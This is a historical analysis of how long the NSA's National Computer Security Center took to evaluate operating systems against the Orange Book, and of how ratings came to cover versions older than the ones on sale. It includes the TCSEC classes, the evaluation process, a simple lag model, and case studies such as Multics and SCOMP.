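# How long NCSC evaluations of multilevel operating systems took, and how ratings fell behind the products

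## What an Orange Book rating covered and how a product earned one

Between 1984 and 1998 the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), graded commercial computer products, chiefly operating systems, on how well they could protect classified information. It used the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), or TCSEC, which first came out in August 1983. Most people in the field call the standard the Orange Book after the color of its cover. It has seven grades, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top.

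The grades mattered commercially. A national policy of 1987 obliged agencies that processed national security information to use systems of class C2, the third grade from the bottom. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that it became hard for a government customer to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. (Steven Lipner worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment in the 1980s and reviewed the standard in draft.)

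A rating applied to one release of the software on named hardware, and vendors kept bringing out new releases. If an evaluation took longer than the interval between releases, buyers had to choose between an older version with a rating and a newer version without one. The size of this gap and the NCSC's attempts to close it both follow from what a rating covered and how evaluators arrived at it.

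### Several clearances on one machine

In the early decades of computing, defense agencies ran classified work in batches on machines inside locked vaults. Time-sharing changed the security problem by letting many people use one machine at once from terminals. Lipner describes a case at the Pentagon, where by 1970 the Air Force Data Service Center wanted programmers with Secret clearances to develop models on a time-sharing system and defense analysts to apply those models to Top Secret data, one classification higher. The system had to let programs pass from the programmers to the analysts without letting the Top Secret data reach the programmers. A multilevel operating system can do this. It holds data of several classifications and serves users of different clearances at once, while keeping each user from data above their clearance.

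Ordinary file permissions are not enough to keep Top Secret data from people cleared only for Secret. Under what the Orange Book calls discretionary access control, a file's owner decides who may read or change it, and any program a user runs has that user's permissions. Suppose one of the Secret-cleared programmers hides a few extra lines in a model, making it a Trojan horse. When an analyst runs the model on Top Secret data, the extra lines copy the data into a file that the programmer can open. The analyst never chose to share the data, but the system allows the copying because the analyst has the right to perform every operation involved.

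Mandatory access control closes that route with rules that the system enforces and users cannot override. The system gives every process, file and device a label with two parts: a classification level *h* (Secret, Top Secret and so on) and a set of categories *C*, such as NUCLEAR or CRYPTO. A running program *s* may read an object *o* only if

*h*(s) ≥ *h*(o) and *C*(s) ⊇ *C*(o),

and may write to it only if

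*h*(s) ≤ *h*(o) and *C*(s) ⊆ *C*(o).

The read condition keeps the programmers out of Top Secret files. The write condition blocks the Trojan horse, because no program in the analyst's Top Secret session can write to a Secret file. An analyst who needs to write a Secret memo opens a session at Secret, since a clearance sets only the highest level at which its holder may work.

This rule is awkward in practice, and some people doubted it was workable. Lipner cites the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, a trial of secure e-mail in which a system based on this model proved almost unusable. Builders worked around the rule with "trusted processes", programs allowed to break it, and each exception weakened the mathematical argument for the system as a whole.

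The Orange Book uses the term trusted computing base (TCB) for the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a system to enforce its security policy. Evaluators examined the TCB. The ideal behind it comes from a 1972 Air Force panel, which proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that mediates every access, protects itself from tampering, and is small and simple enough to analyze completely. The closer a system comes to that ideal, the more of its other code can be faulty or even hostile without breaking the security policy.

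### The classes

Vendors had little reason to seek two of the seven ratings, D and C1. Class D is for products that fail the requirements of every higher class. Class C1 lets a system apply its controls to groups without holding individual users accountable. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, by about 1996 evaluators generally declined products that aimed at C1 because they were usually unfit for processing any classified information.

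| Class | Official name | What it adds to the class below |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | Accountability for each individual user, through logins and an audit trail; permissions down to a single person; clearing of storage before its next use |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | Labels and mandatory access control; an informal model of the security policy |
| B2 | Structured Protection | A formal policy model; mandatory control over all subjects and objects; analysis of covert channels; a TCB with its critical parts separate from the rest; a trusted path between user and TCB; strict configuration management |
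| B3 | Security Domains | A TCB small enough for thorough analysis, without code that the policy does not need; alerts on security events; recovery procedures |
| A1 | Verified Design | No new features; a formal specification of the design, with proofs that it matches the policy model; secure distribution to customers |

A covert channel, as the table uses the term, is a way of leaking information through something that two users share. If a Secret user can find out whether a certain Top Secret file exists, one bit has leaked even though nobody read the file. A trusted path assures users that the login screen comes from the TCB and not from another program imitating it to collect passwords.

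Each class included everything in the classes below it. A product could also earn credit for individual features of a higher class. For example, its entry might read "B1 with the B2 trusted path". The rating then gave only B1-level confidence that the extra feature worked.

The big step between neighboring classes was from B1 to B2. A vendor could reach B1 by adding labels and mandatory access control to an existing operating system. From B2 upward, the software had to be modular, its protection-critical code had to be separate from the rest, and the vendor had to show that a formal model of the policy was consistent. In practice, that meant designing the system with security in mind from the start. The testing rules also changed at B2. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluations* (1988), testing each security mechanism was probably enough up to B1, because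 the architecture of such systems would make it impractical to test every interface. From B2 upward, the vendor had to test every interface of the TCB.

Lipner writes that NCSC staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" and assumed that vendors would build a B1 system and then move on to the higher classes, where the interesting work lay. An early public draft of 1982 had even left the write condition out of B1. A later version restored it so that programmers would not have to handle labels differently on B1 and B2 systems.

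Few vendors earned a rating of B2 or higher. Lipner's table shows 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of successive versions and a few databases and network components. Of these, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1, and 15 at B2, B3 and A1 combined. Lipner attributes the shortage of high ratings mainly to weak demand. Digital Equipment, for example, canceled a high-security system in 1990 because it saw too small a market. The figures therefore don't measure how hard B2 was to build, though vendors would have weighed the difficulty of a redesign against the small number of likely customers.

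### Who did the work, and what a listing meant

The Department of Defense set up its Computer Security Center inside the NSA in 1981 and renamed it the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) in August 1985. A separate NSA organization, the Trusted Product Evaluation Program (TPEP), carried out the evaluations for the NCSC. Its evaluators came from the NSA, from a small group of federally funded research organizations such as the MITRE Corporation and the Aerospace Corporation, and occasionally from the evaluation bodies of friendly governments.

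The government charged no fee, but the vendor paid for travel, training for the evaluation team, the hours its developers spent answering questions, and any testing, documentation and redesign the product still needed. A successful product went onto the Evaluated Products List (EPL), which the NCSC published as a chapter of a quarterly catalogue. Each entry gave the rating and the exact configuration it applied to.

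Evaluators assessed a product apart from any particular installation, so a place on the list did not clear it for use with classified data. The official responsible for each site still had to approve the system as installed there. The National Computer Security Center also warned in its 1988 guide that even the testing specified in the Orange Book could not guarantee that a product had no flaws, and it disclaimed any general government endorsement.

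### From first review to rating in 1992

By 1992 the NCSC had divided the work into four phases, timed to run alongside the vendor's own development.

An evaluation began with a preliminary technical review. The NCSC sent two or three evaluators to the vendor for briefings, and the evaluators wrote a report of 20 to 40 pages on whether the high-level architecture could meet the target class. Based on that report, the NCSC accepted the product, turned it down, or suggested changes. The review worked best during product planning or early in development, when changes were still cheap.

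An accepted product entered the vendor assistance phase, which ideally lasted as long as design and implementation did. A team of three to five evaluators told the vendor how particular design decisions would affect the rating and how they interpreted the Orange Book's requirements for that product. They also reviewed the documents the vendor would have to supply. For C2 and B1, these included a guide to the security features for users, a manual for administrators, design documentation and a test plan. B2 and higher ratings also required a system architecture document, a covert channel analysis, a formal model and top-level specifications. The phase had no fixed length and ended when the team judged the documents to be in reasonable shape.

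In the design analysis phase, the team grew to between five and eight people, depending on the target class and the product's complexity. After the vendor trained them in the system's internals, they worked through all the documentation and wrote an Initial Product Assessment Report of 100 to 200 pages. In it they listed the hardware and software components of the TCB and explained, requirement by requirement, how the product met the target class. Ideally, the vendor entered this phase with the design frozen and the code finished, and left it after a successful alpha or beta test.

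The report went to the Technical Review Board (TRB), a panel of senior computer security specialists. Most were experienced evaluators, but the board could also include academics and people from other federal bodies who had no conflict of interest with vendors. The board read the report, sent comments, and heard the team in person. The team and the board then jointly recommended that the NCSC accept the product for formal evaluation, accept it once the vendor had met certain requirements, or hold another board meeting to settle open questions.

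Formal evaluation began with a Product Bulletin, which publicly announced that a product was under evaluation for a particular class. The team resolved the issues left from the design analysis and wrote tests to add to the vendor's, which made up most of the test plan. For B2 and above, the evaluators also read the source code, checked it against the specifications and looked for ways to break into the system. For A1, they also reviewed the proofs. The team presented the test plan to the TRB before testing began. The vendor fixed any security problems found in testing, and the tests were run again before the team presented the results to the TRB.

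As its last task, the board recommended a rating to NSA management, which made the decision. After management approved a rating, the NCSC published an EPL entry and a Final Evaluation Report, sometimes well after the rating itself. The report was essentially the earlier assessment report with the test results added and, if the vendor asked, its proprietary details removed. In 1992, 30 products were still in the process (11 in vendor assistance, 12 in design analysis and 7 in formal evaluation), compared with 16 evaluated products.

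The board existed because applying the criteria took judgment, and two teams could reach different conclusions. An early example was RACF, IBM's security add-on for its mainframes. The NCSC had named it as a likely C2 product in the 1982 draft of the criteria, but it received only a C1 when its evaluation ended in 1984. Lipner has found no document that gives the reason. Discussion at the time centered on IBM's reluctance to clear storage before reuse, which its engineers thought would slow the system too much.

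Other disputes were about wording. The Orange Book requires C2 systems to control access to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators argued over whether channels between running programs counted. They had such arguments in an electronic forum on Dockmaster, the NCSC's Multics machine. The forum gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. The NCSC eventually set up a formal process for issuing interpretations. Lipner says vendors found it opaque and one-sided, though his judgment deserves less weight because he spent years on the vendor side. It is harder to dispute that the evaluators had the final say, and that vendors could learn of a new interpretation after they had built their product.

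### The entry stages of the mid-1990s

Under the older scheme, vendors repaired their documentation and tests during the evaluation, which made evaluations longer. In the 1990s, the Trusted Product Evaluation Program (TPEP) began requiring vendors to finish that work before a product could enter evaluation. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, last updated in November 1998, describes the revised process.

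A vendor now began by submitting a written proposal. NSA staff judged whether the product had a plausible chance of meeting the criteria and whether the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were likely to buy it. The vendor had to name known government requirements and estimate quantities. A product with no evident market could fail at this stage, however good its security.

A small team then carried out a technical assessment, a quick look at the state of the product and its paperwork. Within three weeks the vendor received a report listing what it still had to do. The team could tell the vendor to hire private consultants, recommend advice from the NSA's own evaluators, or recommend against the product. In rare cases it could send the product straight to the last check before evaluation.

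The NSA's advice was more limited than the old vendor assistance. Typically, two evaluators advised a vendor for a fixed period, mostly by telephone. The NSA reserved this advice for products with new technology, high priority or a large market, and usually told vendors aiming at C2 or B1 to look for commercial help.

A product had to pass an Intensive Preliminary Technical Review (IPTR) before its evaluation could begin. About five evaluators spent 7 to 10 days with the vendor, usually on its premises, checking whether the product and its evidence were ready. The sample schedule for a C2 or B1 product adds up to roughly nine days, with three for presentations by the vendor's developers, four for reading documents and sampling them for gaps, and two for writing the report, which the team finished before it left. If the product passed, the report included a proposed schedule for the evaluation,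 which became part of the legal agreement between the vendor and the NSA. A vendor that was still unprepared at a second IPTR lost its place and had to start again with a new proposal.

A product that passed had to wait in a queue if no evaluators were free, and the NSA ordered the queue by government need and market share. The evaluation then followed the older pattern of training, design analysis, board review and testing, except that for B1 and below the board now considered the design report and the test plan in a single sitting. TPEP also stopped describing a product as "in evaluation" until it had passed an IPTR, so the months or years that a vendor spent getting ready dropped out of the public record. The measured length of an evaluation therefore depends on which event is counted as its start.

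### One release on one hardware base

The National Computer Security Center wrote in 1988 that ratings on the EPL "apply only to the specific hardware/software configurations listed." A decade later, the Center wrote in its procedures that a new version of a rated product does not carry the rating and is not an evaluated product. This applied even to minor revisions that had nothing to do with security.

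A rating applied only to a specific configuration, including its settings. That configuration might depend on a particular hardware feature or require the administrator to turn some option on or off, and the administrator's manual explained how to set it up. A customer who ran the rated release on a different machine, or with the wrong option enabled, was running an unevaluated configuration.

There was a practical reason for this. The evaluators had built an argument about a particular list of components by reading designs, comparing documents and running tests. Changing a component could invalidate a step in that argument, and someone had to examine the change manually to know whether it was harmless.

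The same rule applied during the evaluation. In 1988 the NCSC required that the release under evaluation undergo no further development. Later procedures froze the configuration from the date of the agreement, and the NSA could terminate the evaluation if the configuration changed. Practice seems to have been looser. In about 1996 the NCSC acknowledged that a product might go through several releases and take in fixes during its evaluation, and it advised buyers of such products to consider what they would do if the configuration that earned the rating differed from the one they had bought.

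After a product earned a rating, its vendor could seek a rating for the next release by submitting it for another full evaluation. For classes up to B1, the vendor could instead use the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP), which the NCSC introduced in 1987. Under RAMP, the vendor's own trained staff analyzed the changes and defended that analysis before the TRB.

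## Measuring the gap between the rated version and the current one

A complaint that a security rating came too late may refer to any of three quantities. Evaluation duration is the time from some starting event to the award of the rating. Rating delay is the time from the vendor's release of a version to that version's rating. Version lag is the gap, in months or releases, between the newest rated version and the version the vendor is selling.

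A vendor that starts an evaluation two years before release and gets the rating on release day has a long evaluation duration but no rating delay. If another vendor gets its rating a month after release and never has a later version rated, its rating delay stays at one month, but its version lag grows with every release and may reach five releases after three years.

### Where the clock starts and stops

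In a hypothetical evaluation under the procedures of the mid-1990s, the vendor submits its proposal in month 0, and NSA evaluators begin advising it in month 4. The product passes its readiness review, the IPTR, in month 18. In month 20 the vendor signs the evaluation agreement and freezes the code, after which it only tests and fixes it. The product ships in month 26 and gets its rating in month 30.

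| Starting event | Month | Duration up to the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0 | 30 months |
| Start of advice (called vendor assistance in the older scheme) | 4 | 26 months |
| Successful IPTR | 18 | 12 months |
| Code freeze | 20 | 10 months |

All four durations are accurate. A buyer who wanted the product on release day waited only four months. The duration measured from the proposal matters to a vendor budgeting for the whole effort, and the duration measured from the code freeze is the age of the code when the rating arrives.

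The choice of start date can also create a false trend. After the move to the IPTR, the official duration excluded the vendor's preparation, and in about 1996 the National Computer Security Center said only that preparation time "varies considerably." A two-year evaluation from 1988 and a one-year evaluation from 1996 may therefore have involved the same amount of work. Under the earlier scheme, evaluations can also look too short, because a duration counted from the public announcement of a formal evaluation leaves out the whole design analysis.

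The measured length of an evaluation also depends on which end date is used. The NCSC's estimate of about a year for a C2 or B1 product ran only to the final technical review. Management approval came after that, and the vendor also had to approve the text of the EPL entry. A buyer who relied on the quarterly printed list could then wait up to three more months to learn of the rating.

Average evaluation times leave out evaluations that ended without a rating, however long the vendor and its customers had waited. Under the 1998 procedures of the National Computer Security Center, the NSA could move to terminate an evaluation over any 30-day delay by the vendor. It could also do so if it had accepted a product because the product might win a particular contract, and the contract went to someone else.

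### A simple model

Let *E* be the number of months from the start of an evaluation to the rating, *L* the number of months from the same start to the product's release, and *R* the number of months between releases. The rating arrives *E* − *L* months after release. (If *L* is larger than *E*, the product has its rating before it ships.) Newer releases appear at *L* + *R*, *L* + 2*R* and so on, so on the day of the rating the number of newer releases is

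floor((*E* − *L*)/*R*),

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The rated version is still the current one on that day only if *E* − *L* is smaller than *R*.

Around 1996, the NCSC expected C2 and B1 products to take about twelve months from a successful IPTR to the final review, and it wanted the IPTR to take place about eight months before release. With *E* = 12 and *L* = 8, the rating comes 4 months after release. This is slightly optimistic, because the twelve months end before the listing. The eight-month figure also depended on the NSA assembling an evaluation team as soon as the product passed its IPTR. Every month a product waited for evaluators added a month to *E*.

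How much four months matters depends on *R*. Hammer (1989) wrote in *Rating Maintenance Phase Program*, the NCSC's description of its remedy for this problem, that vendors often marketed a new release every few months and kept several versions in development at once. He gave three and six months as examples of a revision cycle. With a six-month cycle, the rated version stays current for two months after it is rated. With a three-month cycle, it is already one release behind when it is rated. So even an evaluation that ran exactly to the NCSC's plan could produce a rating for a superseded version.

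For the second case, suppose an evaluation takes three years, in line with the usual complaint about the B classes, and the vendor releases a new version every six months. With *E* = 36, *L* = 8 and *R* = 6, the rating comes 28 months after release, when four newer versions exist. The newest came out 24 months after the rated version, so the version lag is 24 months, although the rating delay is 28. A fifth newer version ships two months after the rating.

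Starting evaluation earlier narrows the gap. The NCSC recommended an earlier IPTR for products aimed at B2, B3 or A1, though it did not specify how much earlier. If the vendor in the second case starts 20 months before release instead of 8, the rating comes 16 months after release and the rated version is two releases behind. But evaluation required a finished design and a frozen configuration, so a vendor that starts very early has to hold the design back from the market, and the product is already old when it ships.

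Now suppose the vendor submits products for full evaluations one after another, choosing the newest version each time. When an evaluation ends, the version it covers is *E* months old, counted from the start of that evaluation. That version remains the newest rated one until the next evaluation ends, when it is 2*E* months old. The newest rated version is therefore always between *E* and 2*E* months old, and 1.5*E* on average. Subtracting *L* from any of these ages gives the age since release.

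| *E* | *L* | *R* | Months from release to rating | Newer releases on the day of the rating | Newer releases just before the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 36 | 8 | 6 | 28 | 4 | 10 |
| 36 | 20 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 8 |

The last column shows what buyers would have noticed. A customer who insisted on a rated version could be ten releases behind five years after that version came out, even though the vendor had kept having its products evaluated.

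Evaluations can also overlap. If a vendor starts a new one every *S* months, the newest rated version is between *E* and *E* + *S* months old. Hiring more evaluators can therefore reduce the upper limit, but the lower limit stays at *E*.

Rating maintenance gets around that limit because it does not repeat the evaluation. Suppose that the original version has its rating and that the NCSC lists each later release *m* months after it ships. The current release then has a rating for

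(*R* − *m*)/*R*

of the time, provided that *m* is smaller than *R*. With a release every six months and a listing one month after each, the current release has a rating five-sixths of the time. If releases come every three months, the share falls to two-thirds. If *m* equals or exceeds *R*, the current release never has a rating. Hammer's program aimed for a listing at roughly the same time as the release, which would put *m* near zero.

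*E* does not appear in this formula, so in principle a product with a slow first evaluation could keep up afterwards as well as any other. Rating maintenance does not speed up the first rating, though. In the three-year case, the vendor must account for the changes from four releases before the version it is selling can carry the rating.

The model treats *E* and *R* as independent, but in practice they were not. The NCSC listed changes to the configuration a vendor planned to market as one cause of longer evaluations. A vendor that updated its product during evaluation could get a newer version rated, but later. The count of releases is also somewhat arbitrary. Hammer regarded any release containing a correction as a different product, and by that definition *R* could be only weeks.

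### The buyer's choice

Buyers often had little choice between versions because, as Hammer noted, procurements widely cited the EPL. If a contract demanded a rated system, the buyer took the old version or looked for another vendor. Where the rules left some discretion, the buyer had to weigh an independent examination of the old version against the vendor's word on the new one and whatever confidence carried over from that examination.

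Some of the assurance from an evaluation carried over to later releases, since successive releases usually share most of their code, but it is hard for an outsider to know how much. Hammer warned that two changes, each acceptable alone, can conflict when one relies on a condition that the other has removed. A buyer could not spot such a conflict from a list of new features.

Security fixes made the choice harder, because a customer who installed one no longer had the rated version. Hammer illustrates this with an invented product whose version 1.0 has been evaluated. After 1.1 ships, somebody finds a bug, and the vendor issues the repaired versions 1.0a and 1.1a. After 1.2 ships, a second bug turns up, and the vendor repairs 1.1 and 1.2 but not 1.0, which it has retired. A customer who stayed on the 1.0 line because evaluators had examined it now has a known bug and no repair.

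A version with a known hole could keep its rating while the repaired version waited for one. When an inadvertent bug came to light, the NCSC approved no new ratings until the vendor had eliminated all the bugs it knew of, but it normally left past ratings alone as long as the vendor's maintenance process was sound and the vendor made every reasonable effort to protect users. Its 1988 vendor guide did warn that reported vulnerabilities could change a product's rating. The NCSC did not want customers to put up with known holes, and Hammer suggested that vendors who found a potentially exploitable bug repair or replace every operational system containing it and report to the NCSC weekly until they had finished.

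For a site that was free to choose, the repaired version was probably the better choice at C2 and B1. A known, exploitable bug is a definite danger, and evaluation at those classes gave limited protection against bugs. Hammer called the classes up to B1 "features-oriented rather than assurance-oriented" and accepted that rated products might contain errors that evaluators had missed. From B2 upward, evaluators had read the source code and tried to break in, so a customer who left the rated version gave up much more assurance.

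A buyer could also gamble on the release then in evaluation. If the vendor dropped out or changed the product too much during the evaluation, the buyer was left with an unrated product and perhaps had to pay for a migration.

Version lag also cost vendors money, because they had to keep supporting the rated version alongside newer ones as long as some customers could use only the rated version. According to Hammer, one benefit of rating maintenance was that vendors could more easily stop supporting outdated rated products.

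### Three meanings of "obsolete"

"Obsolete" is an ambiguous description of a rated version four releases behind, because it can mean superseded, unsupported or insecure, and a version is not always all three.

A version is superseded once the vendor sells a newer one. Release dates are enough to establish this, and it is the only one of the three that version lag measures. Superseded software can still be in good order. Customers running Hammer's version 1.0, for example, could get repairs until its vendor retired it.

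A version is unsupported once the vendor has stopped both selling and fixing it. The NCSC called this retirement and asked vendors to report it so that the center could move the product to a separate section of the EPL. A claim that ratings covered unsupported products therefore requires retirement dates, which may fall soon after the next release or years later.

Whether a version is insecure depends on its flaws and on the standard it has to meet. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) pointed out that calling a system secure presupposes some criteria, explicit or implicit. The newest version may be the insecure one. In Hammer's example, the second bug is present in 1.2, the latest release, until the vendor issues the repair. New features also bring code that nobody outside the company has examined, so an older version with all its repairs may be safer.

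The standard could change too. The NCSC kept issuing interpretations of the Orange Book, and later releases of a product in rating maintenance had to comply with them, usually after a grace period of one revision cycle. The Center did not apply interpretations retroactively or withdraw existing ratings because of them, so an old version could hold a B1 rating under a reading of the criteria that its successor could no longer rely on.

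The NCSC's own Dockmaster machine ran on Multics, which had a B2 rating. In about 1996 the Center called it "a very old platform" and was trying to replace it, partly because Multics lacked the network features needed to run a web server.

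## How long B-class evaluations took, and why

Dated records support the usual complaint that the NCSC's B-class evaluations took years, for the early evaluations at the highest classes. The related complaint, that vendors were already selling something newer by the time a rating arrived, is harder to check because few records show which version a vendor was selling on the day of the rating. In the one case where they do, the rated version was still current.

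### The dates

The table lists operating systems that earned ratings, followed by two that their makers canceled before they were rated. A dash means that the surviving accounts omit the detail.

| System and vendor | Class | Start | Rating | Version rated | Version on sale at the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP, Honeywell | A1 | Honeywell's request, July–September 1982 | — (report dated 23 September 1985) | STOP Release 2.1 | — |
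| Multics, Honeywell | B2 | Formal evaluation, December 1982 | 1 September 1985 (report dated 1 June 1986) | MR11.0 with security fixes | MR11.0 |
| System V/MLS, AT&T | B1 | Formal evaluation, October 1988 | — (report dated 18 October 1989) | Release 1.1.2 on UNIX System V Release 3.1.1 | — |
| Secure Xenix, IBM, then Trusted Information Systems | B2 | — | Two ratings, after 1990 | — | — |
| SEVMS, Digital | B1 | — | Three ratings, 1994–1996 | Three different versions | — |
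| Later versions of SCOMP (the XTS line) | — | — | Several, 1990s | — | — |
| Opus, Bull | B3 (target) | — | None; canceled 1988 | None | — |
| VAX/SVS, Digital | A1 (target) | — | None; canceled 1990 | None | — |

SCOMP, the Secure Communications Processor, was a Honeywell minicomputer with its own operating system, STOP. Honeywell requested the evaluation in the fourth quarter of fiscal 1982 (July to September), according to Padilla and Benzel's *Secure Communications Processor STOP Release 2.1* (1985). Their report came out 36 to 39 months later, and the abstract of *Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP). STOP Release 2.1* gives the rating as A1. SCOMP probably received the rating before the report came out, because the NCSC sometimes published reports long after the award. If the delay was nine months, as it was for Multics, the evaluation took 27 to 30 months from the request.

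The evaluation of AT&T's System V/MLS seems to have been quicker. Customers installed this product on standard UNIX System V to add labels, mandatory access control and auditing. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report of American Telephone and Telegraph System V/MLS Release 1.1.2* is dated October 1989 and gives October 1988 as the start of the formal evaluation. But it also describes an earlier developmental phase, without dates, in which evaluators studied the design on paper, so the whole evaluation probably took at least a year.

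The System V/MLS rating covered the add-on together with the UNIX release underneath it, so if AT&T updated either one, the new combination would not be covered. Some equipment on sale was outside the rating from the start. The 3B2/600, the larger of the two rated machines, could take a multiprocessor option that the evaluated configuration did not include.

Only partial records exist for the remaining rated systems. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a UNIX for personal computers, in the mid-1980s, and its designers described it at a conference in 1986. IBM then gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a security consultancy, which completed two B2 evaluations. Lipner names Multics and SCOMP as the only general-purpose operating systems with ratings of B2 or higher by 1990, so the first Xenix rating came about four years or more after the conference paper. Nobody has recorded how much of that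 time went into the evaluation and how much into the change of owner.

Digital's SEVMS, a version of its VMS operating system with mandatory access control, earned ratings more regularly. Smith, in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, counts three evaluations completed between 1994 and 1996, each for a different version. Digital kept submitting new versions, but the pace of ratings doesn't show how old each version was when it was rated, because a vendor can start one evaluation before the previous one has finished.

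Secrecy accounts for some of the gaps. The NCSC restricted its Multics report to government agencies and their contractors. The editor of Multicians, a website about the system and the people who worked on it, began asking for the report in the mid-1990s. At one point nobody at the NSA could find a copy, and official permission to publish it came only in April 2015.

### Multics, the best-documented case

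MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began Multics in 1965 as a time-sharing system for mainframes, and Honeywell turned it into a commercial product in the 1970s. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Information Systems Multics MR11.0* (1986), the formal evaluation began in December 1982, eight months before the first edition of the Orange Book. The timeline on Multicians gives 1 September 1985 as the date of the rating, which makes the evaluation about 33 months long. (Olin Sibert, one of the evaluators, remembers the certificate arriving in July 1985.)

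The evaluators worked unevenly through those 33 months. Sibert believes the early part was mostly administration. At that time the team dealt only with Honeywell's federal sales organization, which had little to do with developing the system. Sibert had taught the evaluators Honeywell's advanced Multics courses, and when he began consulting for the NSA he told them where the developers worked. He considers that a turning point. The evaluators tried to break into the system between February and July 1984, and functional testing followed in the summer of 1985.

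Honeywell had released version MR9.0 in 1981. The version that earned the rating, MR11.0, came out in 1985 with repairs for the significant flaws the evaluators had found the year before. The evaluation took nearly three years, but the rated version had been on sale for eight months at most when the evaluation ended. The June 1986 report still describes MR11.0 as the latest stage of the product line. In the terms of the lag model, the evaluation duration was long but the rating delay was short, because Honeywell kept updating the product during the evaluation.

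However, customers could not install the full rated configuration on the day of the award. Security testing had found minor inconsistencies, and the standard MR11.0 release met B2 only with a set of "security critical fixes", which were available from Honeywell from February 1986, five months after the rating. Buyers waited about 38 months from December 1982 for the complete rated system and about 42 months for the report describing it.

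Bull, a French company involved in Honeywell's computer business, canceled Multics in June 1986, the month the report came out, and closed the Cambridge laboratory that developed it. MIT dates the end of development to 1985 but also lists a final release, MR 12.5, in November 1992, so some maintenance evidently continued. Gary Dixon, who ran the special reviews of security changes for about two years after the laboratory closed, recalls that they were required to keep the B2 certification. It is unclear whether the NCSC formally extended the rating to the later releases. If it did not, the version lag exceeded seven years by the last release.

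### The program as a whole

Because there are so few dated cases, the program's totals are a useful check. In 1992 the NCSC had 30 products at some stage of its process. Lipner's table shows 5 evaluations completed in 1993, 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, which is 33 in all, or 11 a year. At that pace, the program needed nearly three years to complete 30 evaluations. Excluding the 11 products that were still receiving vendor assistance leaves 19, which would have taken about 21 months.

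These figures are rough. The 33 completions include later versions of already rated products, which should have gone faster, and some of the 30 products probably dropped out. Both groups also mix C2 products with the B classes. Even so, the estimate and the dated cases both suggest roughly two to three years in the early 1990s for a product that went through every stage.

Lipner counts 28 evaluations at B1, 6 at B2, 5 at B3 and 4 at A1, but he warns that repeat evaluations make the growth at B1 look more significant than it was. Smith, working from American, British and Australian lists, found that on average 38 percent of the evaluations completed each year since 1987 were repeats. Buyers therefore had considerably fewer different B-class operating systems to choose from than the totals suggest.

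### What officials admitted

Around 1996, the National Computer Security Center estimated one year for C2 and B1 evaluations. It acknowledged that earlier evaluations had taken longer because they had included the vendor's preparation. It said that higher classes still took longer, although its evaluators usually joined those projects earlier in the design, and that it was still looking for ways to shorten the process.

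*A Head Start on Assurance* (Abrams and Toth, eds., 1994) addresses the delay more indirectly. It contains the proceedings of a March 1994 workshop, co-sponsored by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on how to gain confidence in secure systems. The participants agreed that existing policy guidance was based on the computer architectures of the early 1980s and that the field had to respond more quickly to changing technology. One session discussed whether more uniform methods of development and evaluation would make assurance faster and cheaper to obtain.

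That September, Patricia Toth of NIST briefed the federal National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board on "developmental assurance", meaning confidence based on how a vendor builds a product. She said it could help speed up evaluation but would not replace it. The board was also considering whether there was a business case for the Trust Technology Assessment Program, a plan to pass evaluations at B1 and below to commercial laboratories. None of these officials gave a figure for how long evaluations took, but they were evidently looking for a faster process.

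Daniel Faigin, who had written software tools for the evaluators, wrote in *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013) that the process "took far too long" and was very expensive for the government. A reader who had taken part in the work between about 1982 and 1990 replied that evaluated products were "typically years behind the marketplace", and that most were configurations too limited for real use.

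A rated system could be the vendor's latest release and still be behind the marketplace. The rated version of Multics was the latest release in September 1985, but its basic design was 20 years old, and the evaluation left out its TCP/IP networking. The reader's remark is a recollection without names or dates, so it is weak evidence that vendors had superseded their rated versions, though it is better evidence that rated systems lacked things customers wanted.

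### Why evaluations took so long

Evaluators and vendors spent much of the time arguing about what the Orange Book meant. Marvin Schaefer, one of the NCSC's senior staff and a contributor to the standard, describes a dispute about clearing storage before reuse. Everybody agreed that a new file must not contain data from an old one, but they disagreed about whether the system had to wipe a page of storage as soon as it was released from a file or could wait until just before assigning it to another. Users would see no old data either way. Schaefer says that such interpretations "took forever" and that in the end management always settled them by decree.

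He partly blames the evaluators for the delay on Multics. The standard's B2 requirements had been written with Multics in mind, and he believed the evaluators were going out of their way to find fault with it. He intervened in senior staff meetings because the staff took so long to agree.

Sibert says instead that the senior staff remembered Multics as it had been a decade earlier, and that the real product lacked things the Orange Book explicitly required. It did not log successful accesses to files, for example, and its controls on administrators' roles were weak. It also lacked tests of its security features, proper configuration management and much of its design documentation. Sibert's account is more convincing, because he can point to requirements in the published text. Schaefer later conceded that the Orange Book's wording was more ambiguous than its authors had realized, and that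 this had made even a C1 evaluation hard to get through.

Products with an unusual design had more trouble. Lipner describes a distributed system whose TCB ran on a dedicated microcomputer. Its file access controls were unfamiliar, so the evaluators made the vendor build an extra tool that displayed access rights in a form they understood. They also required an isolated TCB on a computer that only administrators used, although no untrusted user or program could reach it. In March 1988, an entry in the NCSC's online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", which gave vendors little basis for planning a schedule.

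Earl Boebert, who had proposed the B2 project to Honeywell's management, thinks the interpretations also became stricter over time, which he calls "criteria creep". Evaluators read the requirements in light of the threats they know about, and those threats keep growing, so a vendor evaluated in 1983 might have to spend more than a competitor evaluated in 1981 to get the same rating. Evaluators who freeze their interpretations knowingly approve outdated protection, but if they keep tightening them, fairness suggests sending the first vendor back through evaluation. Boebert says the program never solved this problem.

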